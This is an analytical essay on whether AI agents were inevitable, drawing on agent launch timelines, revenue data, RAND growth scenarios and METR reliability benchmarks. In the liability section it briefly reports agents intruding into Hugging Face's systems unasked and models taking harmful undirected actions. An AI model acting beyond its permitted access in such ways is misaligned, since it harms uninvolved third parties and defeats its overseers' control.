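| OpenAI's Operator | 23 January 2025 (US Pro subscribers) | Browse and fill in forms, but not place an order or send an email | Became part of ChatGPT agent in July 2025 |
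| Anthropic's Claude Code | 24 February 2025 | Read a project's files; edit and run commands if the user allows it | General release on 22 May 2025 |
| OpenAI's Codex | April 2025 (cloud version in May) | Edit code and run tests | Over 5 million weekly users by July 2026; still separate from chat that November |
| OpenAI's ChatGPT agent | 17 July 2025 | Browse and use a terminal, but not take high-impact actions | Gone by September 2026, replaced by ChatGPT Work |
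| OpenAI's ChatGPT Work | 9 July 2026 | Whatever the user's settings allow, for hours if needed | OpenAI planned in November 2026 to merge it into chat |
| OpenAI's dots | September 2026 | Watch email and calendars and act unprompted, but not make a payment | Reached the $20 plan in December 2026 |

### The AI Agent Index

Staufer and colleagues counted agents more systematically. They began with 95 candidates and kept 30 that were publicly available and widely used, or came from a prominent developer, at the end of 2025. Each agent also had to make at least three tool calls on its own, be able to change things on a computer, and cope with vague instructions. Twenty-four of the 30 had launched or gained major agent features in 2024 or 2025. American companies made 21 of the 30, and Chinese companies made five.

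The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems. Developers had deployed half of them in the second half of 2024, according to Tech Policy Press's *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*. The first edition had looser rules for inclusion, so the second edition's smaller size doesn't mean that agents became rarer.

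The candidate list and the AI Agent Index website show where the other large developers stood.

| Developer | Position at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, Gemini CLI and Gemini Enterprise in the final 30. Gemini waits for a prompt after each set of actions, but Enterprise agents can start when an email arrives and finish with nobody involved. Project Mariner and Jules were also candidates. |
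| Microsoft | Copilot Studio in the final 30. Its agents can also start and finish without a person. |
| Alibaba | Mobile-Agent in the final 30. It operates apps by clicking and typing, with no documented way to stop it. |
| Moonshot | Kimi OK Computer in the final 30, with very little public information about safety. |
| Amazon | None in the final 30. Nova Act, Bedrock Agents and Q Business were candidates. |
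| Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral | No candidates under their own names. |

The Index therefore can't support the claim that every leading laboratory built agents. It also doesn't show that the last four companies refused to build them. Staufer and colleagues used language models to find candidates and looked for finished products, so they could easily have missed a company that supplies models for other people's agents. DeepSeek had already said that it expected to add tool use after R1.

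A more basic limitation of the Index as evidence of convergence is that it only includes agents. A company that had built an excellent tool but no agent would not have been eligible. People who list the "leading" laboratories may make a similar mistake if they would have dropped a laboratory for declining to build agents.

### What convergence is worth

The leading laboratories' convergence on agents is good evidence that agents were hard to avoid if outcome-based reinforcement learning made them so clearly the best product that any competent laboratory would have discovered this for itself. But the same convergence could come from imitation, with one company releasing an agent and the rest following for fear of being left behind. The companies might also have responded to shared influences, since they hire from the same pool of researchers, compete on the same benchmarks and sell to the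 same customers. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and both Amazon and Google invested in it while developing agents of their own.

Some made-up numbers show how much this matters. Say that a laboratory has a 0.9 chance of building agents if they are inevitable and a 0.5 chance if they aren't. Learning that one laboratory built them multiplies the odds of inevitability by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8. Five laboratories that chose independently multiply the odds by

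(0.9/0.5)⁵ = 1.8⁵ ≈ 19.

Someone who started out undecided should now put the odds at about 19 to 1, a probability of 95%. If four of the laboratories copied the fifth, only one laboratory made an independent choice, and the odds are 1.8 to 1, or 64%.

A single holdout would also matter a great deal. If four laboratories independently built agents and a fifth independently declined, the odds would be only about 2.1 to 1 (1.8⁴ × 0.1/0.5). It would therefore be useful to know what the companies missing from the Index were doing.

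The 0.5 is as suspect as the assumption of independence. If agents were not inevitable, the laboratories more realistically faced strong commercial pressure that they could still have resisted together, and each might have built agents with a probability of 0.85. Five independent choices would then give odds of (0.9/0.85)⁵, or about 1.3 to 1, in favour of inevitability. Convergence can therefore be decent evidence of strong pressure while barely helping to distinguish it from strict inevitability.

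### Better models or copied products?

The best evidence for the technical explanation comes from StackBlitz, which tried in early 2024 to build an agent that would write a whole app from a request. Understanding AI reports that the company's chief executive, Eric Simons, said the available models couldn't write accurate enough code. When StackBlitz tested a new generation of models in the middle of the year, its developers realised they could build the product, which became Bolt.new.

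This happened before OpenAI released o1. Anthropic also released computer use only 40 days after o1, on a model it didn't class as a reasoning model. That model still beat o1-preview on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, scoring 49.0%. Reinforcement learning may still have helped. Understanding AI cites a report by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic used a larger, unreleased model to judge this model's answers during training. If so, there was more than one way to train a useful agent, and giving up o1's method would not have been enough to prevent agents. That makes agents look harder to avoid, but reasoning-model training look less like the cause.

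People also seem to prefer agents once they have them. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the number of active Codex users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, and that Codex had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside OpenAI. This suggests that companies weren't only following a fashion, since users didn't have to adopt what they built. However, OpenAI employed or paid all six researchers, and its staff are not typical customers.

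There is also some evidence that the laboratories imitated one another. The programmer Simon Willison observed in *Introducing Operator* (2025) that the interface of OpenAI's Operator looked very similar to Anthropic's computer use demo from the previous October. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025) described AI firms as racing to release agents, and noted that Operator's demos all involved tasks that were already easy without an agent. OpenAI may have released Operator before it was very useful because it was worried about its rivals.

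Copying an interface is quicker than training a model. Within three months of Anthropic's announcement, OpenAI had a list of business partners and a new model trained with reinforcement learning to use a browser, so it had probably started work before the announcement. OpenAI may therefore have copied the look of Anthropic's product but not the decision to build an agent. An internal document from before October 2024 would be much better evidence than the order of release.

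Shared influences are easier to document. DoorDash was among the first companies to explore Anthropic's computer use, and OpenAI then named DoorDash as a partner for Operator. Two-thirds of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied support Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to tools. More importantly, nearly all 30 rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so they may reflect only a handful of decisions about what to train. HubSpot's agents, for example, run only on OpenAI's models, so HubSpot's decision adds little independent evidence about whether the technology had to lead to agents.

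It is hard to say exactly how many of those decisions were independent. More than one seems likely, given how soon Operator followed computer use and how early StackBlitz had tried, but five seems too many. With two, the illustrative odds would be about 3.2 to 1, which is some evidence but wouldn't persuade a sceptic.

### Agreement that didn't last

AI developers have agreed with one another before and then changed course. In 2023 the leading laboratories sold chatbots, not agents, and the same calculation that year could have given odds of 19 to 1 that chatbots were the inevitable form of AI. The laboratories also used most of their computing power for pretraining until 2024, when they began moving a growing share to later stages of training. Agents such as AutoGPT and BabyAGI were briefly popular in 2023.

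A defender of inevitability can reasonably reply that chatbots were popular because agents didn't work yet, and that agents came back as soon as they worked. The products that companies have abandoned mostly support this reply. OpenAI, Perplexity and Opera all released browsers with built-in agents, and Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Introduces ChatGPT Work And Deprecates Atlas Browser* (2026) reports that OpenAI scheduled its browser, Atlas, to stop working on 9 August 2026. But OpenAI moved the browser's agent features into ChatGPT and Codex. That autumn, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise & Edu release notes* announced a model, GPT-6.1 Terra, for ChatGPT Work and Codex but not for ordinary chat.

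Companies have agreed much less about how far agents should act alone. Perplexity's Comet browser gives users little chance to intervene once a task has begun, whereas Operator asked for approval before any significant action. Both products came out in the same year, so the difference reflects how much control each developer chose to leave with the user, not the state of the technology.

The laboratories soon relaxed some of the limits they had chosen. When OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025) announced the cloud agent on 16 May, the agent ran without internet access. By 3 June, users could turn access on. Operator had its user take over at login pages, while dots can, with permission, fill in passwords from a password manager. Other limits have lasted longer. In December 2026, nearly two years after Operator's release, the user of a dot still had to confirm every payment.

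## Agent revenue and the economic pull towards autonomy

The laboratories loosened these limits while their sales were growing very fast. Anthropic's run rate, which is recent sales scaled up to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. It passed $30 billion in April 2026, according to a company statement quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic's run-rate revenue skyrockets past USD 30 billion mark* (2026). CNA's *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* gives $47 billion for May. These totals are poor evidence for the value premise because they include chat subscriptions and models that other companies buy for their own software. Revenue from agents alone would be better evidence, but those figures are harder to find.

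### Revenue by product

Claude Code has the longest series of revenue figures. Anthropic put the product's annualised revenue at over $200 million in July 2025, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic could soon be valued at $170 billion* (2025). *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, gives run rates of about $2.5 billion in February 2026, over $10 billion at the end of April and over $14 billion in June. These are press figures. PitchBook (2026), which tracks private companies, gives only $2.5 billion, but this matches the February figure and was probably out of date. Anthropic's total run rate was $47 billion in May and about $65 billion at the end of July, so if the June figure is right, Claude Code brought in roughly 22% to 30% of the company's revenue.

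Cursor's annualized revenue was $500 million in June 2025. It passed $2 billion in February 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in The Indian Express' *Why SpaceX is spending $60 billion to acquire AI coding startup Cursor* (2026). By June 2026, it was about $2.6 billion from business customers alone, according to company data in Outlook Business' *SpaceX Acquires AI Coding Startup Cursor for $60 Bn* (2026).

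OpenAI has publicised how many people use Codex, but not all of them pay for it. 虎嗅网's *OpenAI Codex周活跃用户5个月从60万猛增至500万，逆袭AI Agent赛道* (2026) attributes part of Codex's growth in early 2026 to free allowances. By August, the head of Codex was claiming 20 million weekly users, though internal OpenAI data suggest this figure may also include ChatGPT Work users.

Anthropic's Cowork, an agent for office work, has no separate revenue figure either. The nearest figure is in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026), which reports that business users who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month on Claude.

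| Product | Latest figure | Who states it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Over $14 billion, June 2026 | 虎嗅网 | Run rate |
| Cursor | About $2.6 billion, June 2026 | The company, via Outlook Business | Run rate, business customers only |
| Codex | 20 million a week, August 2026 | OpenAI's head of Codex, via 虎嗅网 | Users, possibly including ChatGPT Work |
| Cowork | Under $75 a month, October 2026 | Anthropic, via Rijo | Average spending on all Claude products by business users who don't code |

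Adding up the revenue figures would count some money twice. Cursor has used Anthropic's models, so part of what a customer pays Cursor can appear again in Anthropic's sales. A Claude subscription can also cover both chat and Claude Code, so any split of its revenue between them is partly an accounting choice. Separating chat revenue from agent revenue became even harder once Claude's chat and Cowork shared a screen.

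### What a run rate leaves out

Anthropic calculates its run rate by annualising 28 days of usage charges and one month of subscriptions, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) explains. A customer who spent $1 million in those 28 days and then left would add about $13 million to the run rate.

Press reports of run rates can also be badly wrong. In September 2026, CNA's *OpenAI's annualized recurring revenue nears $70 billion, source says* relied on one unnamed person. The true figure was about $50 billion, according to Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026). Investors had increased an earlier figure of $40 billion by 70% and ignored differences in how OpenAI and Anthropic annualise revenue. Financial Express' *Anthropic’s annualised revenue tops $100 billion ahead of possible November IPO* (2026)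 relayed a similar report about Anthropic, whose filing later gave $81 billion for the end of October.

Agents are also expensive to run. Anthropic says that its agent products use more computing power than its other products. Computing costs equaled 55% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026, down from 201% a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and the blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted it as profitable. In the third quarter, it made an operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, attributes the loss to $5 billion of short-term computing capacity. These results combine the cost of running Claude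 Code with the cost of training new models, so they don't show whether the agent itself makes money.

Anthropic has also promised to buy far more computing power. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports commitments of $900.9 billion, of which $70.7 billion, or 87% of the October run rate, falls due in the year to September 2027. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that the company's customers can leave at any time. Anthropic therefore needs customers who will use a lot of computing power, and agents use more of it than chat does. The commitments increase the pressure to sell agents, but Anthropic created this part of the pressure itself by signing them.

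It is too early to know whether demand will last. Anthropic's revenue was $4.7 billion between January and March 2026 and more than twice as much, $11.6 billion, over the next three months. It then grew by a little under half in the third quarter. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) raises the possibility that demand for Claude Code is close to saturation. One tracking firm found that Claude Code grew by 5.2% in the four weeks to 10 August, while Codex grew by 20.8%. This is bad for Anthropic, but it doesn't weaken the value premise, because customers who switch from Claude Code to Codex still want an agent.

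Customers who were already paying Anthropic a year earlier now spend about nine times as much, which is good evidence that they found its products useful. However, *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business*, by Muppidi and Hirsch, reports that five customers supply about a quarter of its revenue. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that another 5% to 7% comes from customers who break the terms of service, and that these probably include laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. Such laboratories are paying for answers to train on, and may have no work for an agent to do.

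### Autonomy or a better assistant?

Even lasting, profitable sales of agents wouldn't show that buyers want autonomy. When the programmer with the broken payroll software switches from a 2023 chatbot to Claude Code, she gets a much better model that can read her files, and she no longer has to copy code back and forth. She can also let it work unsupervised, but she might pay for those other improvements alone and still approve every edit.

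Pricing makes the revenue harder to interpret. Most of Anthropic's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, and the company expects this to continue, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026). An agent that runs the payroll tests forty times can therefore bring in more money than a chatbot that suggests one correction, even if the resulting program is the same. Conversely, Anthropic claims that Claude Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by about 40% compared with Opus 5, so a customer with a fixed amount of work would pay Anthropic less and be better off.

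Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026), citing Anthropic's prospectus, reports that Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026 and that engineers increasingly "direct and review" its work. This is some evidence that engineers delegate coding to Claude, but the 90% figure is little evidence of how often they intervene, because Claude could write all of an engineer's code whether the engineer approved each edit or left it to work unattended.

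The average Anthropic engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At that rate, someone who used to write 100 lines a day would now be responsible for more than 4,500, which is too many to read with the same care. Some of the checking has probably stopped or moved to software, and Anthropic uses Claude to review code as well as write it.

This is still weak evidence about customers. Nobody outside Anthropic has verified the figures, and the prospectus doesn't define a contribution or give the share of Claude's code that people later correct. Anthropic also sells Claude Code, so it benefits from showing how much its own staff rely on it. Records of how often ordinary users turn on automatic approval, and how often they interrupt a task, would be much better evidence. A trial in which a company sold the same model at the same price with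 and without compulsory approval would be better still.

People outside programming spend less than $75 a month on AI, which suggests that they don't yet hand over much work. That is a reasonable price for a good assistant, but very little for something that does a large part of an office worker's job. This may change, since Anthropic reports that Cowork's early adoption was faster than Claude Code's, and about a fifth of Codex's users in June 2026 weren't developers. For now, agents have had their clearest commercial success in software, where automatic tests can catch many of their mistakes. Somebody has to read a marketing plan to find its mistakes, because there is no equivalent test.

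### RAND's tool world and agent world

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a report for the research organisation RAND, estimates how much autonomy might eventually be worth to the whole economy. It compares two extremes. In Tool World, AI makes workers and researchers more productive but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI can do tasks at least as well as people can, and can make copies of itself. Sytsma ran many simulations of both worlds from 2025 to 2045, varying the assumptions that economists are unsure about.

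Agent World's economy grew faster than Tool World's by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. By 2045 it was about 3.6 times as large, though the report also gives "three times" and "nearly four times".

The typical result is smaller than the average. A steady lead of 3.8 percentage points in annual growth would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large after twenty years, and a lead of 2.6 points would make it about 1.7 times as large. The average is higher because growth compounds, so a few runs with explosive growth raise it. In some simulations, Agent World's economy ended up several orders of magnitude larger.

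Much of the gap follows from how Sytsma defines the two worlds. His model belongs to a family in which growth depends on new ideas, and ideas depend on the number of researchers. In a standard version by the economist Charles Jones, ideas grow in the long run at the rate

g = λn / (1 − φ).

Here n is the growth rate of the number of researchers, λ allows for duplicated work, and φ, which is below 1, measures how much existing ideas help people find new ones. If λ = 1 and φ = −1, ideas get harder to find as they accumulate, and they grow half as fast as the number of researchers. Ideas then grow by 0.5% a year if the number of researchers grows by 1%, and by 5% if researchers are software and their number grows by 10%. A tool that doubles every researcher's output once speeds up progress for a while but leaves n unchanged, so growth eventually falls back to its old rate.

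Sytsma calls Agent World's advantage unsurprising, because he defined Tool World as limited by human population growth. On average, tools add only 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in his model. If tools kept improving, so that each researcher achieved more every year, they could have some of the same effect as a growing number of researchers. If they added 1.5 points, for example, the average gap would shrink from 3.8 points to 2.5.

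The two worlds differ in capability as well as autonomy, since Agent World has general AI at or above human level and Tool World has a collection of narrow systems. A very capable general system that only answered questions would fit neither, so the 3.8 points include the value of greater intelligence as well as the value of letting it act. The largest gains, of 25 points or more a year by 2045, appear when agents make up at least 90% of the research workforce, a much larger role than they have when engineers direct Claude Code.

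Tool World still grew faster in about 2% of the simulations, because the agents were inefficient and had too little computing power. More importantly, Sytsma assumes that developers have solved the safety problems and that the transition costs little, and he treats his results as an upper bound. He estimates that giving up agents until 2045 would be worthwhile only if it brought other benefits worth 1.2 to 2.8 times current annual GDP, depending on attitudes to risk.

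The risk of a catastrophe could outweigh even that gain. If losing control of AI agents would do damage equal to fifty years of current output, a probability of between 2.4% and 5.6% would be enough to cancel the gain. People who disagree about whether agents are worth the risk may therefore accept the same growth model and disagree only about the probability of catastrophe.

### Accidents, liability and insurance

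Smaller accidents matter more to an ordinary buyer. Dropping human review makes financial sense if

w > pL,

where w is the cost of the review, p is the extra chance of a serious mistake without it, and L is what the mistake would cost the buyer. Suppose reviewing a payroll repair costs $60, and skipping the review adds a one in a thousand chance of a disastrous payroll. If the disaster would cost $50,000, skipping the review saves $60 for an expected loss of $50. If it would cost $100,000, the expected loss is $100 and the review is worth keeping.

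Better agents should make serious mistakes less often. But as companies trust agents with more, the remaining mistakes can do more harm, since an agent that can send money can do damage that one limited to editing code cannot. This may be partly why OpenAI still made users confirm every payment by a dot while it relaxed other limits.

Buyers may ignore losses that fall on other people. For example, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hadn't asked them to do anything. If the law makes developers or their customers pay for this sort of damage, the cost becomes part of L and supervision looks like better value. Insurance would have a similar effect by turning a small chance of a huge loss into a regular bill. An insurer might charge less if a person approved every payment, or refuse to cover an agent that could make payments alone.

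Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its models have taken "harmful actions that no user or third party directed", and that harm from its models could expose it to product liability claims. Companies list such risks partly to protect themselves in court, so the disclosure doesn't show how large the liability would be. Safety problems have already delayed some sales. OpenAI cancelled the planned launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after deciding that the model didn't meet its safety standards, and Anthropic delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, but both companies kept selling agents.

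The value premise therefore supports the claim of strong pressure, much more so in software than elsewhere. It doesn't establish conditional or strict inevitability, which also depend on the spread and coordination premises. The pressure depends partly on law. If courts made developers pay for all the damage their agents caused, companies might still sell agents everywhere but have good commercial reasons to keep a person in charge of the most dangerous actions.

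## How reliable agents are and what they add to output

How much supervision an agent needs depends on how often it fails, and even small failure rates add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish with probability

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37.

At 99.9% per step, the probability is about 0.90. An agent could improve this much by making fewer mistakes, or by noticing and repairing nine out of every ten it makes.

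### An agent's half-life

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, applied this reasoning to time. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail at every moment of a task, where the task's length is the time a skilled person would need for it. The agent's chance of completing a task of length t is then

P(t) = 0.5^(t/T₅₀),

where T₅₀ is its 50% time horizon. Doubling the length squares the chance of success. An agent with an even chance of completing Monday's work therefore has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

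The model also predicts how much the horizon shrinks as the required reliability rises. The 80% horizon should be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. The fraction is about 1/70 at 99% and about 1/700 at 99.9%. An agent with a 50% horizon of five hours would have a horizon of about four minutes at 99% and less than half a minute at 99.9%.

Ord found that this curve fitted METR's early 2025 results roughly as well as METR's own curve, though he didn't run a formal statistical comparison. People seemed to follow a different curve. METR's human testers completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 0.4% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better at recovering from mistakes, but averaging strong and weak testers together could produce the same pattern.

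Reasoning also seems to help models recover from errors. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments in which early errors made later ones more likely in models that answered without a chain of thought. The open model Qwen3 stayed fairly accurate after 100 turns when it reasoned first. However, just prompting a model to reconsider can make it replace correct answers with wrong ones.

### How METR measures time horizons

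METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete a set of tasks as fast as they can, and averages their successful times. It then puts a model in a scaffold, runs it six times on each task and fits a curve to the results:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/T₅₀)^β).

Here β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and the 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

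METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon measures the difficulty of a task, not how long an agent can work alone, and that agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The human testers start with no knowledge of the project, so a two-hour task is closer to what a new freelancer could do in two hours than to what someone who has maintained the software for years could do.

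| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
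| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours | Too long to measure reliably |

The first five figures come from METR (2026), which re-estimated them in January on a larger set of tasks. In March METR corrected a modelling mistake, lowering its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

The growth rate depends heavily on where the trend starts. In the January figures, horizons doubled every 196 days since 2019, or about 3.6-fold a year, but every 89 days since 2024, or about 17-fold a year. The rate also depends on the choice of tasks. METR's older set gave a doubling time of 109 days since 2024.

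A tenfold increase in AI time horizons may not always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some of the growth between GPT-4 and the first reasoning models look less impressive. The later growth can't be dismissed in the same way, because it occurred in a range where longer tasks were harder for AI.

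### Why METR stopped trusting its longest horizons

To find the limit of a model's ability, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and by 2026 it was running out of them. The January set had 228 tasks, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31 and estimated the times for the rest. Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving few that could set an upper limit, so its interval is wide, from 5 to 66 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) called the set nearly saturated, and in May METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

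A model can also be unreliable on tasks much shorter than its 50% horizon. On METR's older set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes, but its 80% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds four times in five, was 27 minutes. A constant failure rate per minute would have given an 80% horizon of about 93 minutes.

METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had had an even chance of success, all six attempts at a task would have had the same result only about 3% of the time. Compounding errors therefore can't fully explain the failures, many of which came from particular tasks that the model couldn't do. Retrying doesn't help with those tasks, but a company that can recognise them in advance can leave them to people and delegate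 the others.

### Messier work

The tasks in METR's original suite are self-contained, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, Lee (2026) points out that real tasks are often tied to other tasks and people, that goals change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether a finished job was done well. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin adds that METR's human testers were a very small and biased sample, and concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers.

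Witkin's criticisms cast more doubt on the length of the horizons than on their growth. If every human time were twice as long as it should be, correcting the error would halve every horizon but leave the doubling time unchanged. The trend would be misleading if the errors were larger for longer tasks, which is a reasonable worry because METR relied on estimates for 26 of its 31 longest tasks.

METR has since tried to test less tidy work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its measurements on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added longer and more open-ended tasks, and found exponential improvement on some abilities but weaker results where models needed judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's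 staff considered none useful. Even there, newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 were "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

In 2025, agents did much worse on paid freelance work than on METR's tasks. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released that October, uses 240 projects that freelancers had completed for clients, including animations, architectural plans and games. Human judges decide whether a reasonable client would accept an agent's version. The best agent at launch, Manus, met that standard on 2.5% of the projects. GPT-5 already had a horizon of more than three hours on METR's tasks by then, but the freelance projects were longer, with a median of about 11.5 hours, and most weren't programming. The score is too old to show what agents can do now, but it shows that a long horizon on software tasks was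 little guarantee of success at other work.

AI companies have more recent evidence from their own researchers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October 2026. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

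These results also fit a mixture of easy and hard tasks better than a constant failure rate. If agents complete 46% of tasks of one length, a constant failure rate predicts that they will complete 21% of tasks twice as long, but OpenAI found that they completed 35%.

OpenAI's September 2026 report found that people had intervened in over half of its agents' successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes that seemingly complete work can still contain mistakes that take substantial effort to correct. The number of finished tasks therefore overstates how much work researchers can leave to agents.

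Naam reads the company data much more pessimistically in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and broken tools. Extrapolations from METR's benchmark gave horizons 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. METR had expected some gap because a field expert can work up to ten times faster than a generally skilled programmer, but even a tenfold difference leaves a factor of three or four unexplained.

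Some of Naam's pessimism comes from using an 80% success threshold. An agent that failed more than a fifth of tasks at every length would have no 80% horizon, even if it completed all the others. At the 50% threshold, OpenAI's agents were close to managing tasks of two to four hours. Researchers may also assign harder work as agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. Naam is still right that a benchmark horizon of many hours is a badly misleading description of daily work.

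### From more code to more software

In METR's best-known productivity study, from 2025, sixteen experienced open-source developers worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. Tasks took them 19% longer when AI was allowed. They had expected AI to make them faster and still believed afterwards that it had, so developers' own impressions are poor evidence of productivity.

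The trial used the tools of early 2025, before most agent products existed. In METR's follow-up, published in February 2026, developers who had returned from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits took 4% less. Both estimates were uncertain enough that AI may have had no effect. Many developers also kept some tasks out of the study because they were no longer willing to do them without AI. If AI helped most with those tasks, the estimates understated the time saved. METR thought developers were probably faster with AI by 2026, but that its data were weak evidence of how much faster.

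Larger studies found a bigger increase in the amount of code. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that 802 developers produced 2.09 times as many merge requests, which are proposed changes to a shared program. Merge requests range from fixes for serious faults to spelling corrections, so their number doesn't show how much useful software was added.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in September 2026 that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Amdahl's law, which Gwern used to argue for removing human reviewers, may explain the gap between coding and releases. Suppose, for illustration, that writing code took about 36% of the effort behind a release. If it became 2.8 times as fast while testing, design and review stayed the same, releases would rise by 30%. A company can accept the smaller gain or, as Gwern would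 expect, hand testing and review to AI as well.

Agents' contribution to AI research is harder to measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test in which METR gave six models up to $10,000 each to speed up the training of a small language model, a problem that volunteers had already worked on for about two years. METR compared what people and agents would spend to get the same improvement. People needed roughly $2,500 for each 1% speedup. Agents were cheaper only on budgets below a limit that ranged from $0 to $3,300, depending on the model. GPT-5 achieved no real improvement, while the newer GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 achieved about 1% and 1.5%. The test was unusually hard because people had already found about 77 improvements, presumably including the easy ones.

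After spending 11 weeks at Anthropic, four METR researchers concluded in November that AI development there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models (Mother Jones, *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?*, 2026). Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders can't check that explanation. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

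Most companies are far from this sort of gain. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40% of companies with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, compared with 27% a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37%. Profits may lag behind adoption while companies reorganise, and competition can force companies to pass savings on to customers. Still, if agents were already doing a large part of most companies' work, more managers should have noticed an effect on profit.

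### Will useful autonomy stay limited?

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, argues that people conclude far too much from METR's chart. He says that a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all, and that tasks lasting a day or two leave out the months-long projects that software engineers oversee. He also attributes much of the recent progress to tools such as code interpreters and automatic verification. If he is right, the progress may continue mainly in areas where software can check the answer. Newsroom America quotes a similar view from the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor, who wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

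The usual reply is that agents have been improving much faster than people expected. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best 50% horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that her forecasts for software engineering felt "much too conservative". She didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because the longest tasks were too few and too uncertain.

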